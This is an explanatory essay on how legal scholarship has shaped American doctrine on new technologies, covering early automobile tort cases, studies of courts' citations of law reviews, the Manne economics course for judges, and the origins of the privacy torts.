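# How legal scholarship on new technologies has changed court doctrine and legislation

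## How courts make law and what counts as scholarly influence

American law comes partly from legislatures, which pass statutes, and partly from judges, who decide disputes and give written reasons that later judges follow. The judge-made part is called the common law. An earlier decision that a court follows is a precedent, and the rules and tests that courts build up for one type of dispute are called doctrine. Nothing that law professors and other legal writers publish is binding, but judges and legislators have sometimes taken a rule, a test or a whole statute from their work, including when a new technology arrives.

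Injuries from machines mostly fall under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person does not have to prove such a failure under strict liability. Much of the argument over trains, cars and factory goods has been about which rule should apply.

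Legislatures leave most of this law to the courts. Eisenberg argues in *Legal Reasoning* that this is because legislators spend most of their limited time on public matters such as taxation and crime, and lack the staff to write rules for private disputes systematically. When they do pass a statute on private dealings, they often enact a text drafted by a private organisation. One is the American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, practitioners and professors that publishes influential summaries of, and proposals for, American law.

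Tort law also differs from state to state. Each state's supreme court has final authority over its common law, so a ruling from Oregon may persuade a judge in Ohio but does not bind one. Peck notes in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* that four states and the District of Columbia still apply contributory negligence, which prevents an injured person who was even slightly at fault from recovering anything. Congress could impose one national rule but has seldom tried. Small manufacturers asked it to do so for defective products in the 1970s, and according to Drake (2010), in *The Tort Revolution*, they got a modest law in the early 1980s that let businesses pool their insurance risks. A professor who proposes a new tort rule therefore has to convince some fifty courts separately. Copyright, patents and much of computer crime rest on federal statutes, so a single Supreme Court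 decision can change the law in those areas for the whole country.

### Machines that no precedent mentions

*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) describes the traditional picture, in which a judge notices that a new dispute resembles an old one and decides it the same way. Wilson's review of *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, by the legal scholar Edward Levi, sets out the steps Levi identified in this process. The judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule inherent in the earlier one, and applies that rule to the later one.

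Early car cases show how much a ruling on a new technology can depend on what the judge thinks it resembles. In 1905 a young man driving a borrowed car through Atlanta ran over and killed a boy. The boy's mother sued the car's owner and the men who ran the shop where he kept it. Her lawyers argued that a car belonged in the same class as a ferocious animal, whose keeper was strictly liable for what it did. The Court of Appeals of Georgia rejected that argument in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907). Judge Powell wrote that cars were not in a class with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil-disposed mules", since the danger came from the driver. Until the state passed a statute on motoring, courts would apply older precedents and the law on "cognate subjects", and the mother lost under those precedents.

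Other judges also compared new machines with familiar things. In *Nason v. West*, a New York case of 1900 about a car that frightened a horse, the judge pointed out that bicycles and electric street cars had frightened horses too, and that a four-ox wagon on a city street probably would. In the 1890s, a manufacturer owed nothing to anyone except its own buyer unless the product was inherently dangerous to life, as poison was. Missouri's supreme court had to decide in 1892 whether a threshing machine met that description, after a cylinder flew apart and killed a farmhand. Drake recounts that the court classed the thresher with handsaws, and the farmhand's widow got nothing.

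Eisenberg thinks the traditional picture, in which courts reason by analogy, is mostly wrong. He read all 84 common law cases in three randomly chosen volumes of state court reports and found only three that reasoned this way. In the rest, he argues, a binding rule already covered the facts. His sample is weak evidence about how courts handle new technology, because nearly all of the cases are ordinary disputes. But he also predicts that a court with no binding rule will borrow an authoritative rule from elsewhere, or write a new one, before it follows a case that is only loosely similar. If he is right, writers outside the courts have more room to influence the law than the traditional picture suggests, because a court can borrow a well-drafted rule from a respected book.

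Sometimes several existing rules could apply to a new technology. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, list these overlaps, along with gaps, among the legal uncertainties that technology creates. *Lewis* looks more like an overlap than a gap, since the lawyers cited animal law, the law of employers and agents, and a line of cases about children who play on railway turntables. A scholar can help by arguing for one comparison over the rest. Writers on self-driving cars have proposed comparing them to elevators, autopilots and human beings, and *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* proposes horses, because a horse also perceives and interprets its surroundings.

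In *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, Graham observes that the first lawsuits over an invention often differ from later ones, yet the rules from those first cases persist. Graham also observes that comparisons based on outward form tend to hold up poorly over time.

Judges seldom announce that they are changing the law. Richard Nixon, the future president, surveyed thirty years of car cases as a law student in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation* (Nixon 1936). He wrote that courts had insisted almost without exception that the rules for cars were the rules of the horse and buggy, while they built a large body of law that applied to little besides cars. One such rule, from 1909, required a driver at night to go slowly enough to stop within the reach of the headlights. The legal historians Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White argue more generally that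 outside pressure for change is "almost always filtered through received doctrinal frameworks" (quoted in Sharkey 2023, a review of their book). A proposal that a judge can present as a continuation of old cases should then fare better than one that openly departs from them. Its influence will also be harder to trace, because the judge will credit the old cases.

### Which parts of a judgment count

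Appeals go to a panel of judges, who vote. The majority opinion gives the result and the reasons that lower courts in that state must follow. A judge who agrees with the result for different reasons may write a concurrence, and one who disagrees may write a dissent. Neither is law, but both can become law later. Justice Roger Traynor of California argued in a 1944 concurrence that manufacturers should be strictly liable for defective products, and nearly two decades later he wrote the majority opinion adopting that rule.

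Even majority opinions contain dicta, which are remarks that the court did not need in order to decide the case and that later courts may ignore. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was coming should get out of the car and look. Nixon classes this as dictum. It drew much comment but did not noticeably slow the trend away from such fixed rules, and in 1934 Justice Benjamin Cardozo refused to apply it. A scholar whose idea appears only in a dissent or a dictum has reached a judge but has not yet changed the law.

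### Who writes about law, and for whom

| Kind of writing | What it is | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Law review article | An argument about a legal problem, in a journal that law students usually edit | Other professors; judges' clerks and appeal lawyers when a case raises the point |
| Treatise | A book that sets out a whole field, with the cases behind each rule | Practising lawyers and judges |
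| Casebook | Edited judgments with notes and questions | Law students, some of whom become judges |
| Restatement | An ALI text that sets out common law rules; it binds no court until a court adopts it | Judges and the lawyers who appear before them |
| Principles of the Law | An ALI text that recommends rules where there is too little case law to restate | Legislatures, agencies, private institutions and sometimes courts |
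| Model code | A statute ready for enactment | Legislators |
| Amicus brief | A written argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case | The judges in that case |

Treatises and casebooks shape the law partly by grouping cases into subjects. There was no "law of automobiles" until someone gathered the cases under that name. Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard have published an open-access casebook, *Technology Law*, to do the same for their own subject (University of Richmond, *Technology and the law*, 2026). English textbooks do not bind courts, but the English judge Lord Goff thought the best of them did the job that written codes do on the Continent. Beatson (2012), himself a judge, quotes Goff's remark that it is "difficult to overestimate the influence of the jurist in England today". The remark is good evidence that judges read legal scholarship, but weaker evidence that they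 would have decided cases differently without it.

Restatements recommend rules as well as summarizing existing law, though the name suggests only a summary. The director of the American Law Institute (ALI) describes the four steps of drafting one in *Clarifying the Nature of the ALI's Work* (2017). The drafters, usually professors, first find the rule that most states follow. They then look at the trend, so if thirty states have adopted one rule but the twenty that considered the question most recently adopted another, the twenty matter. Third, they ask which rule fits best with the rest of the law. Finally, they ask which rule is more desirable, where social science may help. A Restatement may reject the majority rule as long as it does so openly and explains why. A draft becomes the institute's position only after both its governing council and its members approve it (American Law Institute,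 2025). Judges who cite a Restatement do not always make clear whether they are relying on it as a summary of existing law or as a recommendation.

### Four levels of influence

The weakest level of influence is citation, where a court mentions a work. The *Lewis* judgment cites Huddy's treatise on automobiles for the point that an employer is not liable for what a driver does outside the job. In the same passage, Judge Powell called that doctrine "so well established as to require no citation of authority". The treatise saved the court some time in finding car cases, but the result would have been the same without it.

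Adoption means that a court takes a work's rule or wording as its own. *Cuker v. Mikalauskas* (1997), a dispute over when shareholders may sue a company's directors on the company's behalf, is an unusually explicit example. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed ten sections of the ALI's *Principles of Corporate Governance* and wrote that it "specifically" adopted them.

A doctrine spreads when other courts adopt it. Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, traced 23 new tort doctrines through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. Lutz, in *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States*, followed eight and found that certain states, including some that had not been early adopters, led their neighbours. Judges often copy neighbouring courts, and the original author can go uncited. In 2011, for example, a Texas appeal court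 applied a rule about employers who keep control over a contractor's work. It quoted the rule from an earlier Texas case and mentioned the Restatement section behind it only in parentheses.

The highest level is decisive influence, which means the law would probably have been different without the work. A court's judgment alone cannot establish this, because the claim is about what would have happened otherwise.

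An invented example shows the difference between citation, adoption and spread. Suppose delivery robots begin knocking people over on pavements, and a professor named Hale publishes an article proposing that the operator should pay for every injury unless the robot had stopped at least two metres away. An Ohio court cites the article in a footnote but decides the case on ordinary negligence. A year later the Oregon Supreme Court adopts the two-metre test, quoting it in a majority opinion and ordering an operator to pay under it. The test then spreads to fourteen more states over ten years, most of them citing Oregon rather than Hale.

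Hale's article was probably decisive if no court had ever used a distance before and the injured woman's lawyers in Oregon took the test from it. It was probably not decisive if courts in Maine and Utah arrived at much the same distance from old steamroller cases, with nobody in the courtroom having heard of Hale, or if the robot makers had already written two metres into their own safety standard.

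### Evidence of influence and rival causes

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check, but it can easily be misread. A work must come before a legal change to have influenced it, but the change may already have been under way when the work was published. The influence of Restatements is especially hard to judge this way because their drafters deliberately look for trends in the law, so later decisions that agree with a Restatement might have come out the same way without it.

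Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence, especially when a phrase or list of factors is so unusual that two people are unlikely to have invented it separately. Even then, the borrowed idea may do little to determine the outcome. The law professor Guido Calabresi suggested in the 1960s that liability should fall on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. Peck notes that in a 2019 Supreme Court case about asbestos parts, the majority and the dissent both reasoned in those terms but disagreed about which manufacturer had the duty to warn.

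Lawyers' briefs help show how an idea reached the judges, for example by quoting a scholar's article. If lawyers were already making the same argument before the article appeared, the scholar may have recorded an idea that courts would have adopted anyway. The most useful comparison, where one exists, is with courts that faced the same problem but never saw the article. If they reached the same rule, the case that the article was decisive is weak.

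Historians of tort law disagree about what causes major changes in the law. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that waves of technological change explain the most important transformations. Drake credits a group of professors and judges with the move to strict liability for products, and notes that nobody ran an organised litigation campaign for it like the NAACP's against segregation. Engstrom and Green (2021), in *Of Immanence and Lizard Lips*, draw on their own work on Restatements and see tort law as "built from the bottom up, not the top down", out of messy and shifting forces.

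Technology surely explains why the cases arose, but it explains less well which rule courts adopted. According to Gifford, the machines of the Industrial Revolution pushed courts from strict liability to negligence, while the product cases of the twentieth century moved them in the opposite direction. Something else must explain the direction, and scholarship is one candidate. Organised interests are another. Peck attributes much of the later retreat from strict product liability to manufacturers and insurers who fought to limit what they owed. Public opinion may also influence judges and legislators, though it is rarely cited.

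### Routes from scholarship into law

Ideas have travelled from scholars into American law on new technologies by eight main routes:

- Proposing a right that courts have not yet recognised, as Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis did for privacy in 1890.
- Classifying cases, so that scattered rulings become a named set of wrongs.
- Drafting a Restatement. Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, on strict liability for defective products, is the best-known product of this route.
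- Supplying a test that judges can apply where a statute or precedent is vague.
- Limiting a statute, by persuading courts to read broad words narrowly.
- Bringing economic evidence about what a rule does to investment, research or safety.
- Drafting legislation, alone or with a legislator's staff.
- Teaching judges, either in courses for sitting judges or decades earlier in law school.

Teaching in law school is the hardest of these to trace, because a judge may apply an idea decades after learning it, without citing anyone. Drake argues that the students who absorbed new theories of law in the 1920s became the judges and professors who remade product liability in the 1950s and 1960s.

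## What citation counts and a judge-training study show

Citation is the weakest level of influence, but it is the only one researchers can count by computer across hundreds of thousands of cases. Several have done so, partly because prominent judges had publicly said they had little use for law reviews. *The Use of Legal Scholarship by the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Schwartz and Petherbridge, 2011) collects some of these complaints. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge and former law professor, objected in 1992 to "abstract scholarship that has little relevance to concrete issues". Dennis Jacobs, chief judge of the federal appeals court in New York, said in 2007 that he had not opened a law review in years. Chief Justice John Roberts said in 2010 that he did not pay much attention to academic articles and thought they were not particularly helpful to judges or practising lawyers. Other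 judges disagreed. John Minor Wisdom, an appeals judge in New Orleans, told his clerks to look for a good article on the point in any law review, not just those of five famous law schools.

### Why the counts seem to disagree

*The Declining Use of Legal Scholarship by Courts* (McClintock, 1998) seemed to strongly support the complaints. McClintock searched Westlaw, a commercial database of judgments, for citations of forty leading law reviews in three two-year periods: 1975–76, 1985–86 and 1995–96. Total citations in the courts he covered fell by 47.35% between the first period and the last. The fall was 58.6% at the Supreme Court, 56.0% in the federal appeals courts, 46.8% in the state supreme courts and 24.8% in the federal trial courts. Citations of the *Harvard Law Review* fell from 1,513 to 513.

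Schwartz and Petherbridge examined all the reported opinions of the federal appeals courts (those that the courts publish as precedents) from 1950 to 2008. Of 296,098 opinions, 22,479 (7.6%) cited at least one law review article. That share was more than two and a half times as high in 1999–2008 as in the 1950s.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of years. In Schwartz and Petherbridge's data, citing peaked somewhere between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s, declined for seven or eight years, and levelled off around 1990, well above its 1950s level. McClintock's first two periods fall around that peak and his last falls after the levelling off, so he saw only the decline.

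The two studies also counted different things. McClintock added up citations, while Schwartz and Petherbridge counted an opinion once however many articles it cited. If a judge used to cite five articles in each opinion and now cites one, McClintock's method shows an 80% fall and theirs shows no change. McClintock also counted only citations to a fixed list of general law reviews, chosen because other academics cited them often. If a judge switched from the *Harvard Law Review* to a specialist journal on bankruptcy, he would miss the new citations, but Schwartz and Petherbridge would still count the opinions. Nobody has rerun one study with the other's method, so it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

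A fault in the Westlaw database affects both citation studies. After circulating a draft, Schwartz and Petherbridge discovered that Westlaw had deleted the spaces from some citations, mostly in opinions from before about 1997, so their search missed them. Correcting for this turned an apparent rise in citations since the late 1980s into a flat trend. The same fault would hide more of the older citations in McClintock's study than the recent ones, so it cannot explain the fall he found.

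*An Empirical Assessment of the Supreme Court's Use of Legal Scholarship* (2012), a second study by Schwartz and Petherbridge, found that the Court cited legal scholarship in 32.21% of its decisions between 1949 and 2009, according to a summary on SCOTUSblog. That is more than four times the rate for the appeals courts, but the two rates are not directly comparable. A Supreme Court decision often contains a majority opinion, a concurrence and a dissent, and the decision counts if any of them cites an article. The Court also chooses most of its cases and tends to choose hard ones, and the study found that the justices were more likely to use scholarship in difficult cases.

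### The Supreme Court since 2005

The justices now cite articles much more often than they did when Roberts made his remark. *The U.S. Supreme Court's Increasing Use of Legal Scholarship* (Burnworth, 2026) begins with *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Court limited nationwide injunctions, orders that let a single trial judge block a federal policy across the country. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion cited the law professor Samuel Bray eleven times, drawing on four of his articles.

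Burnworth's own data end before *CASA*. They cover 3,002 opinions from the time Roberts joined the Court in 2005 through the term that began in 2023. The share of opinions that cited a law review article rose from 5% in the 2008 term to 33.3% in the 2020 term. The number of citations rose from 13 in the 2008 term to a peak of 199 in the 2022 term, although the Court was deciding fewer cases. The share also depends on whether one counts opinions or cases. On average, 17.3% of the opinions in a term cited an article, but 30% of the cases did (388 of 1,282).

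Roberts's 2010 remark therefore described his own Court fairly at the time, but it no longer does. Edwards complained in 1992, soon after citations by the appeals courts had stopped falling. The evidence only partly supports his view of the kind of article judges want. McClintock reports that in 1996 Deborah Merritt and Melanie Putnam compared the articles courts cited most with the thirty that scholars cited most. Judges had cited only twelve of the scholars' thirty. Half of those thirty were about race or sex discrimination, compared with one of the articles courts cited most. But many of the articles that courts did cite were highly theoretical, so theory alone does not stop judges from citing an article.

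Conservative justices account for much of the recent rise in citations of legal scholarship at the Supreme Court. Newton's 2012 study found that only 13.3% of Justice Clarence Thomas's opinions from 2001 to 2011 cited an article, which made him one of the least likely justices to do so. Burnworth puts him at 27% for 2005 to 2023. Conservative justices now write more of the Court's opinions, but a SCOTUSblog article comparing Newton's results with later years found that their rate of citation had also risen sharply. By contrast, Schwartz and Petherbridge found that in the appeals courts between 1990 and 2008, the more conservative a court was, the less it cited scholarship.

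One plausible reason for the change is that the Court increasingly decides constitutional cases by asking what the law was in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and historical articles provide evidence of this. Another is that conservative justices now have more sympathetic scholars to cite. Twelve of the thirteen professors the Court cited most had ties to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Burnworth used a rough test for such ties. He counted anyone who had spoken at two or more of the society's events, then removed three well-known liberals by hand.

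A few judges do much of the citing, and a few professors are cited far more often than the rest. Schwartz and Petherbridge found that about 14% of appeals court judges accounted for half of all citations in those courts from 1990 to 2008. The median judge had thirteen opinions that cited an article, while Richard Posner, Frank Easterbrook and Edward Becker each had more than 340 citations. Posner and Easterbrook had both been professors. Judges with heavier workloads cited less, and courts with more constitutional cases cited more. At the Supreme Court, 631 of the 921 professors in Burnworth's data appear only once, and fourteen appear more than ten times. A professor with a proposal about a new technology thus depends a good deal on which judge gets the case. The rise in citations at the Supreme Court may not help such a professor much, since the cases with the most citations were about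 guns, religious liberty, college admissions and the powers of federal agencies.

### Why a citation is a poor measure of influence

Some citations play no part in the decision. A judge may decide a case first and then look for an article to support the result, or a clerk may add one to a finished draft. Schwartz and Petherbridge quote a joke that judges use articles as drunks use lampposts, "more for support than for illumination". Above the Law's *The Highest Cites In The Land* (2023) gives an example from an opinion by Thomas, who cited Schauer and Spellman's article on analogy, alongside another, as authority for comparing situations far apart in time. The justices often use articles this way when case law alone does not give them the support they want. Empirical SCOTUS's *With a Little Help from Academic Scholarship* (2018) suggests that they may also be writing partly for professors,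 who read the opinions and like to see their work cited.

*CASA* shows how hard it is to tell whether scholarship influenced a decision or only supported it. Eleven citations are good evidence that Barrett found Bray's history useful in writing the opinion, but weak evidence that she or anyone else would have voted differently without it, since the government was already asking the Court to restrict these injunctions. Burnworth does not try to determine why the justices cite what they cite.

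Citation counts also miss much of scholarship's influence. Edwards himself said that he used legal scholarship without citing it, so citation studies always underestimate its usefulness. Schwartz and Petherbridge left out treatises and other books, which judges praise even when they complain about articles. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has said that he requires his clerks to include law review articles in the background binders they prepare for him, so an article can shape his view of a case without being cited in the opinion.

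Ideas also reach courts through briefs. Legalytics, a newsletter that analyses court data, found 103 amicus briefs by scholars that the Supreme Court had cited between its 2015 and 2024 terms. More than 2,300 scholars had contributed to them. A search for law review names would miss these citations. By SCOTUSblog's count, historians wrote seven of the cited briefs and economists another seven, so this route is open to people who never publish in a law review.

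Schwartz and Petherbridge suggest that judges who prefer to credit old cases may even leave out an article because it influenced their decision. A dissenting judge who wants the law to change, however, has reason to cite it. The Supreme Court's first citation of a law review, which McClintock dates to 1896, was in a dissent. In Burnworth's data, dissents still cite articles somewhat more often than majority opinions do (20.9% against 17.2%), though dissents have also been getting longer.

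Citations by other professors are no better a guide to what reaches the courts. Harrison and Mashburn found in *Citations, Justifications, and the Troubled State of Legal Scholarship* that these citations depend heavily on the journal's rank and where the author went to law school. Courts were less sensitive to this prestige, although Harvard's and Yale's main law reviews still supply about a fifth of the Supreme Court's citations. Counts limited to one doctrine, such as those of fair use opinions, can measure influence better because they can record which test each court applied.

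### The Manne economics course for judges

A stronger test would change what some judges know and then compare how they rule. A course in economics for American federal judges came close to that. Henry Manne, a law professor, founded it in 1976, and it ran once or twice a year until 1998. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) compared judges' decisions before and after they attended.

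The course taught law and economics, an approach that evaluates legal rules by their costs, benefits and the incentives they create. Under this approach, a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of the accident multiplied by the loss. A 1% chance of a $50,000 injury is an expected loss of $500, so a defendant who could have prevented it for $300 was negligent. Many of these ideas were standard economics, but lawyers associated the movement with opposition to regulation.

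Judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and their families invited. Corporations and conservative foundations provided much of the money. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, in letters that focused on antitrust law, and getting it from ten of them within weeks. The lecturers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who was more supportive of government intervention. According to George Priest, a law professor who taught on the course, Manne kept the liberal economists to topics on which they could do little harm. Judges of both parties praised the course, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, who wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun".

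The main difficulty for the study is that judges who sign up for an economics course may already be changing their minds. The course's admissions process reduces this problem because it made the year a judge attended partly a matter of chance. The course admitted applicants in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for a later session. Older judges tended to attend earlier, but the appointing president's party did not predict the year.

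Ash and colleagues describe the method in full in an October 2024 manuscript. They left judges who never attended the course out of the main comparison because those judges already differed from the others and were changing at a different pace. They measured how much each judge's record changed after the course, then compared that with the change over the same years among judges who attended at other times. Suppose a judge who attended in 1980 voted against federal agencies 40% of the time before the course and 56% after, while a colleague who did not attend until 1986 went from 40% to 42% over the same years. The estimated effect would be 14 percentage points.

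The comparison also has to allow for changes in the cases themselves. Federal appeals courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so two judges on one court in one year should get a similar mix. The study therefore compares judges within the same court and year. In simplified form, the equation is:

*decision = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + γ × (1 if the judge has already attended, otherwise 0) + other factors + error*

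Gamma (γ) is the estimated effect of the course. The data were about 200,000 appeals cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from the federal trial courts, beginning in 1992. The researchers measured economic language with software that scores how close an opinion's wording is to a short list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". This method picks up economic reasoning even in opinions that use none of the listed terms.

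| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | About 0.3 standard deviations within six years; about 0.5 before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may already have been shifting before the course |
| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases | Up 30 percentage points within six years | Coders had labelled only about 5% of cases |
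| Prison sentence imposed after conviction | Up about 6 percentage points | An earlier trend remains possible |
| Length of sentence | Up about 19.6% | Depends more on the statistical model |

(A standard deviation measures how widely a set of scores normally varies.)

The effect on agency votes matters most for a study of influence because it concerns who won rather than how the judge wrote. It was large, at about half a standard deviation. But in most versions of the analysis, these votes also showed a statistically significant trend in the three years before judges attended the course. Judges who were already turning against the agencies may have chosen that moment to apply. When the analysis allows each judge a separate trend over time, the earlier trend disappears and the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out this kind of self-selection.

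The results for language and agency votes also depend on giving each judge's year equal weight. Neither effect holds up when courts and years with more cases get more weight, though both return if the researchers limit the most extreme weights. The language result also stops being statistically significant when the comparison includes judges who never attended, apparently because those judges picked up economics from other sources. The agency and sentencing results hold up when those judges are included.

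The sentencing result is harder to interpret because the course did not emphasise criminal law. Economics could also support either harsher or lighter sentences, since harsher penalties may deter crime but prison is expensive and takes people out of work. After the course, judges became 8 points more likely to imprison people convicted of crimes other than drug offences. For drug offences, the estimate was 4 points and not statistically significant. The researchers connect the smaller estimate for drug offences with Friedman, who used to open his lectures with the case for legalising drugs, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

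The 2024 manuscript does not support some of the larger claims in earlier versions. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues wrote that judges who sat with trained colleagues picked up economic language from them, which would have been direct evidence of spread. In the 2024 manuscript, they report little evidence of such spillovers. They had also reported laxer enforcement of antitrust law, but that manuscript covers only about 100 antitrust cases, and most of its antitrust estimates are too imprecise to show an effect.

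Even so, the study is better evidence that ideas change rulings than any citation count, because two weeks of economics should have made no difference if judges only applied existing law or only voted with their party. Using their most cautious figure, a 5-point rise in conservative votes on labour and regulation, Ash and colleagues calculate that the course changed about 9% of the votes that would not otherwise have been conservative. They add that the course could account for about a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They reached that figure by multiplying the 5 points by the share of judges who attended, so it is at best an indication of scale.

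It is unclear exactly what persuaded the judges. The organisers sent them further reading and invited them to later events, and some judges took advanced courses. Judges appointed by Republican presidents were more likely to join the Federalist Society after attending. Judges who had attended at some point were more likely than others to hire clerks from George Mason, the law school that housed Manne's centre. The estimates therefore combine the effects of the lectures and the contacts that followed. They apply only to judges who chose to attend, and mainly to the first few years afterwards.

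A single article is a much weaker intervention than two weeks of teaching by famous economists, and the study doesn't show how much an article could influence a judge. An average effect also can't explain a particular ruling. In 1993 Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to make local companies pay for a new water supply after the groundwater was polluted. He called the decision "arbitrary and capricious", a standard ground for overturning agency action, and he might well have ruled the same way without the course.

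The study hardly covers new technology. It sorts appeals into eight subjects, including labour, regulation, civil rights and privacy, but technology is not one of them. It also covers only federal judges, although Manne's centre taught state judges too and most tort law comes from state courts.

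## The privacy torts: an article that proposed a right and another that classified the cases

The most famous example of legal scholarship changing tort law also comes from state courts. In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that people should be able to sue for invasion of privacy. No court had yet based a decision on such a right, but almost every American state now recognises at least part of it. In 1960 William Prosser, the leading torts scholar of his day, sorted the cases that had followed into four separate torts, and courts adopted his list.

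Warren and Brandeis were not professors. They had graduated second and first in their class at Harvard Law School and practised together for ten years, until Warren left in 1889 to run his late father's business. Brandeis had helped found the *Harvard Law Review* and was its first treasurer, and he and Warren had already published articles there on the law of ponds. Glancy (1979), in *The Invention of the Right to Privacy*, suspects that they also wanted to advertise their firm and give a young journal some lively copy.

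### An argument from letters, etchings and photographs

Warren and Brandeis, in *The Right to Privacy*, complained of newspapers that sold gossip and of cameras fast enough to photograph people who had not agreed to pose. A recent example was the case of the actress Marion Manola, who in June 1890 asked a New York court to stop the manager of her theatre company from using a photograph of her in tights. He and a photographer had taken it by flashlight from a box during a performance. The court granted a temporary order, and nobody appeared to oppose making it permanent.

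Existing law offered little to most people in Manola's position. Libel law protects reputation, so it was no use against an accurate picture or a true story. Courts would not compensate hurt feelings unless the defendant had also violated a recognised right. Warren and Brandeis therefore looked for a right that courts already enforced, and started with the law on unpublished letters.

Anyone who wrote a letter or kept a diary could stop other people from publishing it, however worthless it was as literature. Copyright statutes secured the profits of publication, whereas this older rule let writers decide whether to publish at all. Judges usually said the rule protected property. Warren and Brandeis thought *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an English case of 1849, showed why this explanation was wrong. Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own amusement. A workman kept some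 extra prints, which reached a man named Strange, who planned an exhibition and printed a catalogue. The court forbade both the exhibition and the catalogue. But the owner of a copyright in a picture cannot stop others from describing it, so the court must have been protecting something besides property in the pictures. Warren and Brandeis made the same point with the example of a man who writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Nobody who found the letter could lawfully publish that fact, even though the fact is not a literary work.

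In other cases, judges had relied on contract or trust. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), a photographer took a woman's portrait in the ordinary way, then displayed it and sold copies. The court stopped him because his contract with her implied that he would not. During argument, the judge asked her lawyer about a photographer who took the picture "on the sly", and the lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to enforce.

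When a portrait required a sitting, the photographer almost always dealt with the person in the picture, and a court could find an implied promise in those dealings. Portable cameras let strangers take pictures without making any such promise, so Warren and Brandeis concluded that protection had to come from tort law, as a right that holds against everybody. They called the principle behind the old cases "an inviolate personality", and wrote that the law had "no new principle to formulate" in extending it to people's appearance, words and private relationships.

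They also proposed limits. The right would not cover matters of public interest, so a newspaper could report that a candidate for Congress could not spell, but could not report the same about a private person. The right would end once people published the facts themselves or agreed to publication, and the law would probably ignore spoken gossip. Within those limits, publishers could not defend themselves by showing that the story was true or that they meant no harm. Victims could claim damages for hurt feelings and, in a few cases, an injunction.

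The weak point in Warren and Brandeis's argument was that the judges in all these cases had given other reasons for their decisions. Warren and Brandeis accepted the results but rejected the reasons. A judge who thought a precedent stood only for its stated reasons did not have to accept their argument.

### New York refuses and Georgia accepts

Some lower courts in New York soon accepted the idea. In 1892 one judge stopped a plan to put up a statue of a dead woman, and in 1893 another stopped a newspaper from printing a person's portrait and asking readers to vote on the sitter's popularity. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the statue ruling in 1895, reasoning that any right of privacy would have died with the woman. It left open whether living people had such a right. The Supreme Court of Georgia later surveyed these early cases in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance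 Co.* (1905).

The Court of Appeals of New York had to answer that question in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). Abigail Roberson complained that a flour company had circulated about 25,000 copies of her portrait without asking her, under the words "Flour of the Family", and that they hung in shops and saloons. She said people who recognised her had jeered at her and the shock had made her ill. She wanted $15,000 and an order against further printing. Two lower courts ruled in her favour, but the Court of Appeals ruled against her by four votes to three.

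Chief Judge Alton Parker called Warren and Brandeis's article "clever" and summarised its argument fairly, but he gave it the wrong title, one nearly identical to that of a magazine essay by the journalist E. L. Godkin that Warren and Brandeis had cited. He concluded that the English cases did not establish a right of privacy. He also expected a flood of lawsuits, because he thought a right to be let alone would have to cover insults and spoken remarks as well as pictures. Warren and Brandeis had excluded most spoken gossip, but Parker did not believe courts could draw such a line once they had accepted the principle.

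Parker added that the legislature could ban the use of a person's picture or name in advertising without consent. The legislature passed a similar law in 1903, after what Gandhi, writing for History.com, describes as public anger at the decision. The statute let people sue if someone used their "name, portrait, or picture" without consent "for purposes of trade". It was closer to Parker's suggestion than to the general right that Warren and Brandeis wanted, and it did nothing about newspaper gossip. Gandhi calls it the first state law on the right to privacy, but California had passed one in 1899 that prohibited publishing most people's portraits without their written consent. Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, describe the California law as ineffective, and the state repealed it in 1915.

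The Georgia Supreme Court considered similar facts in *Pavesich*. An insurance advertisement in the *Atlanta Constitution* showed the artist Paolo Pavesich beside a sickly, badly dressed man. The text quoted Pavesich as saying he had bought life insurance while he was healthy, but he had never held a policy with the company. The court ruled unanimously for him. In *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort*, Allen (2012) identifies the court as the first state high court to recognise a separate privacy tort.

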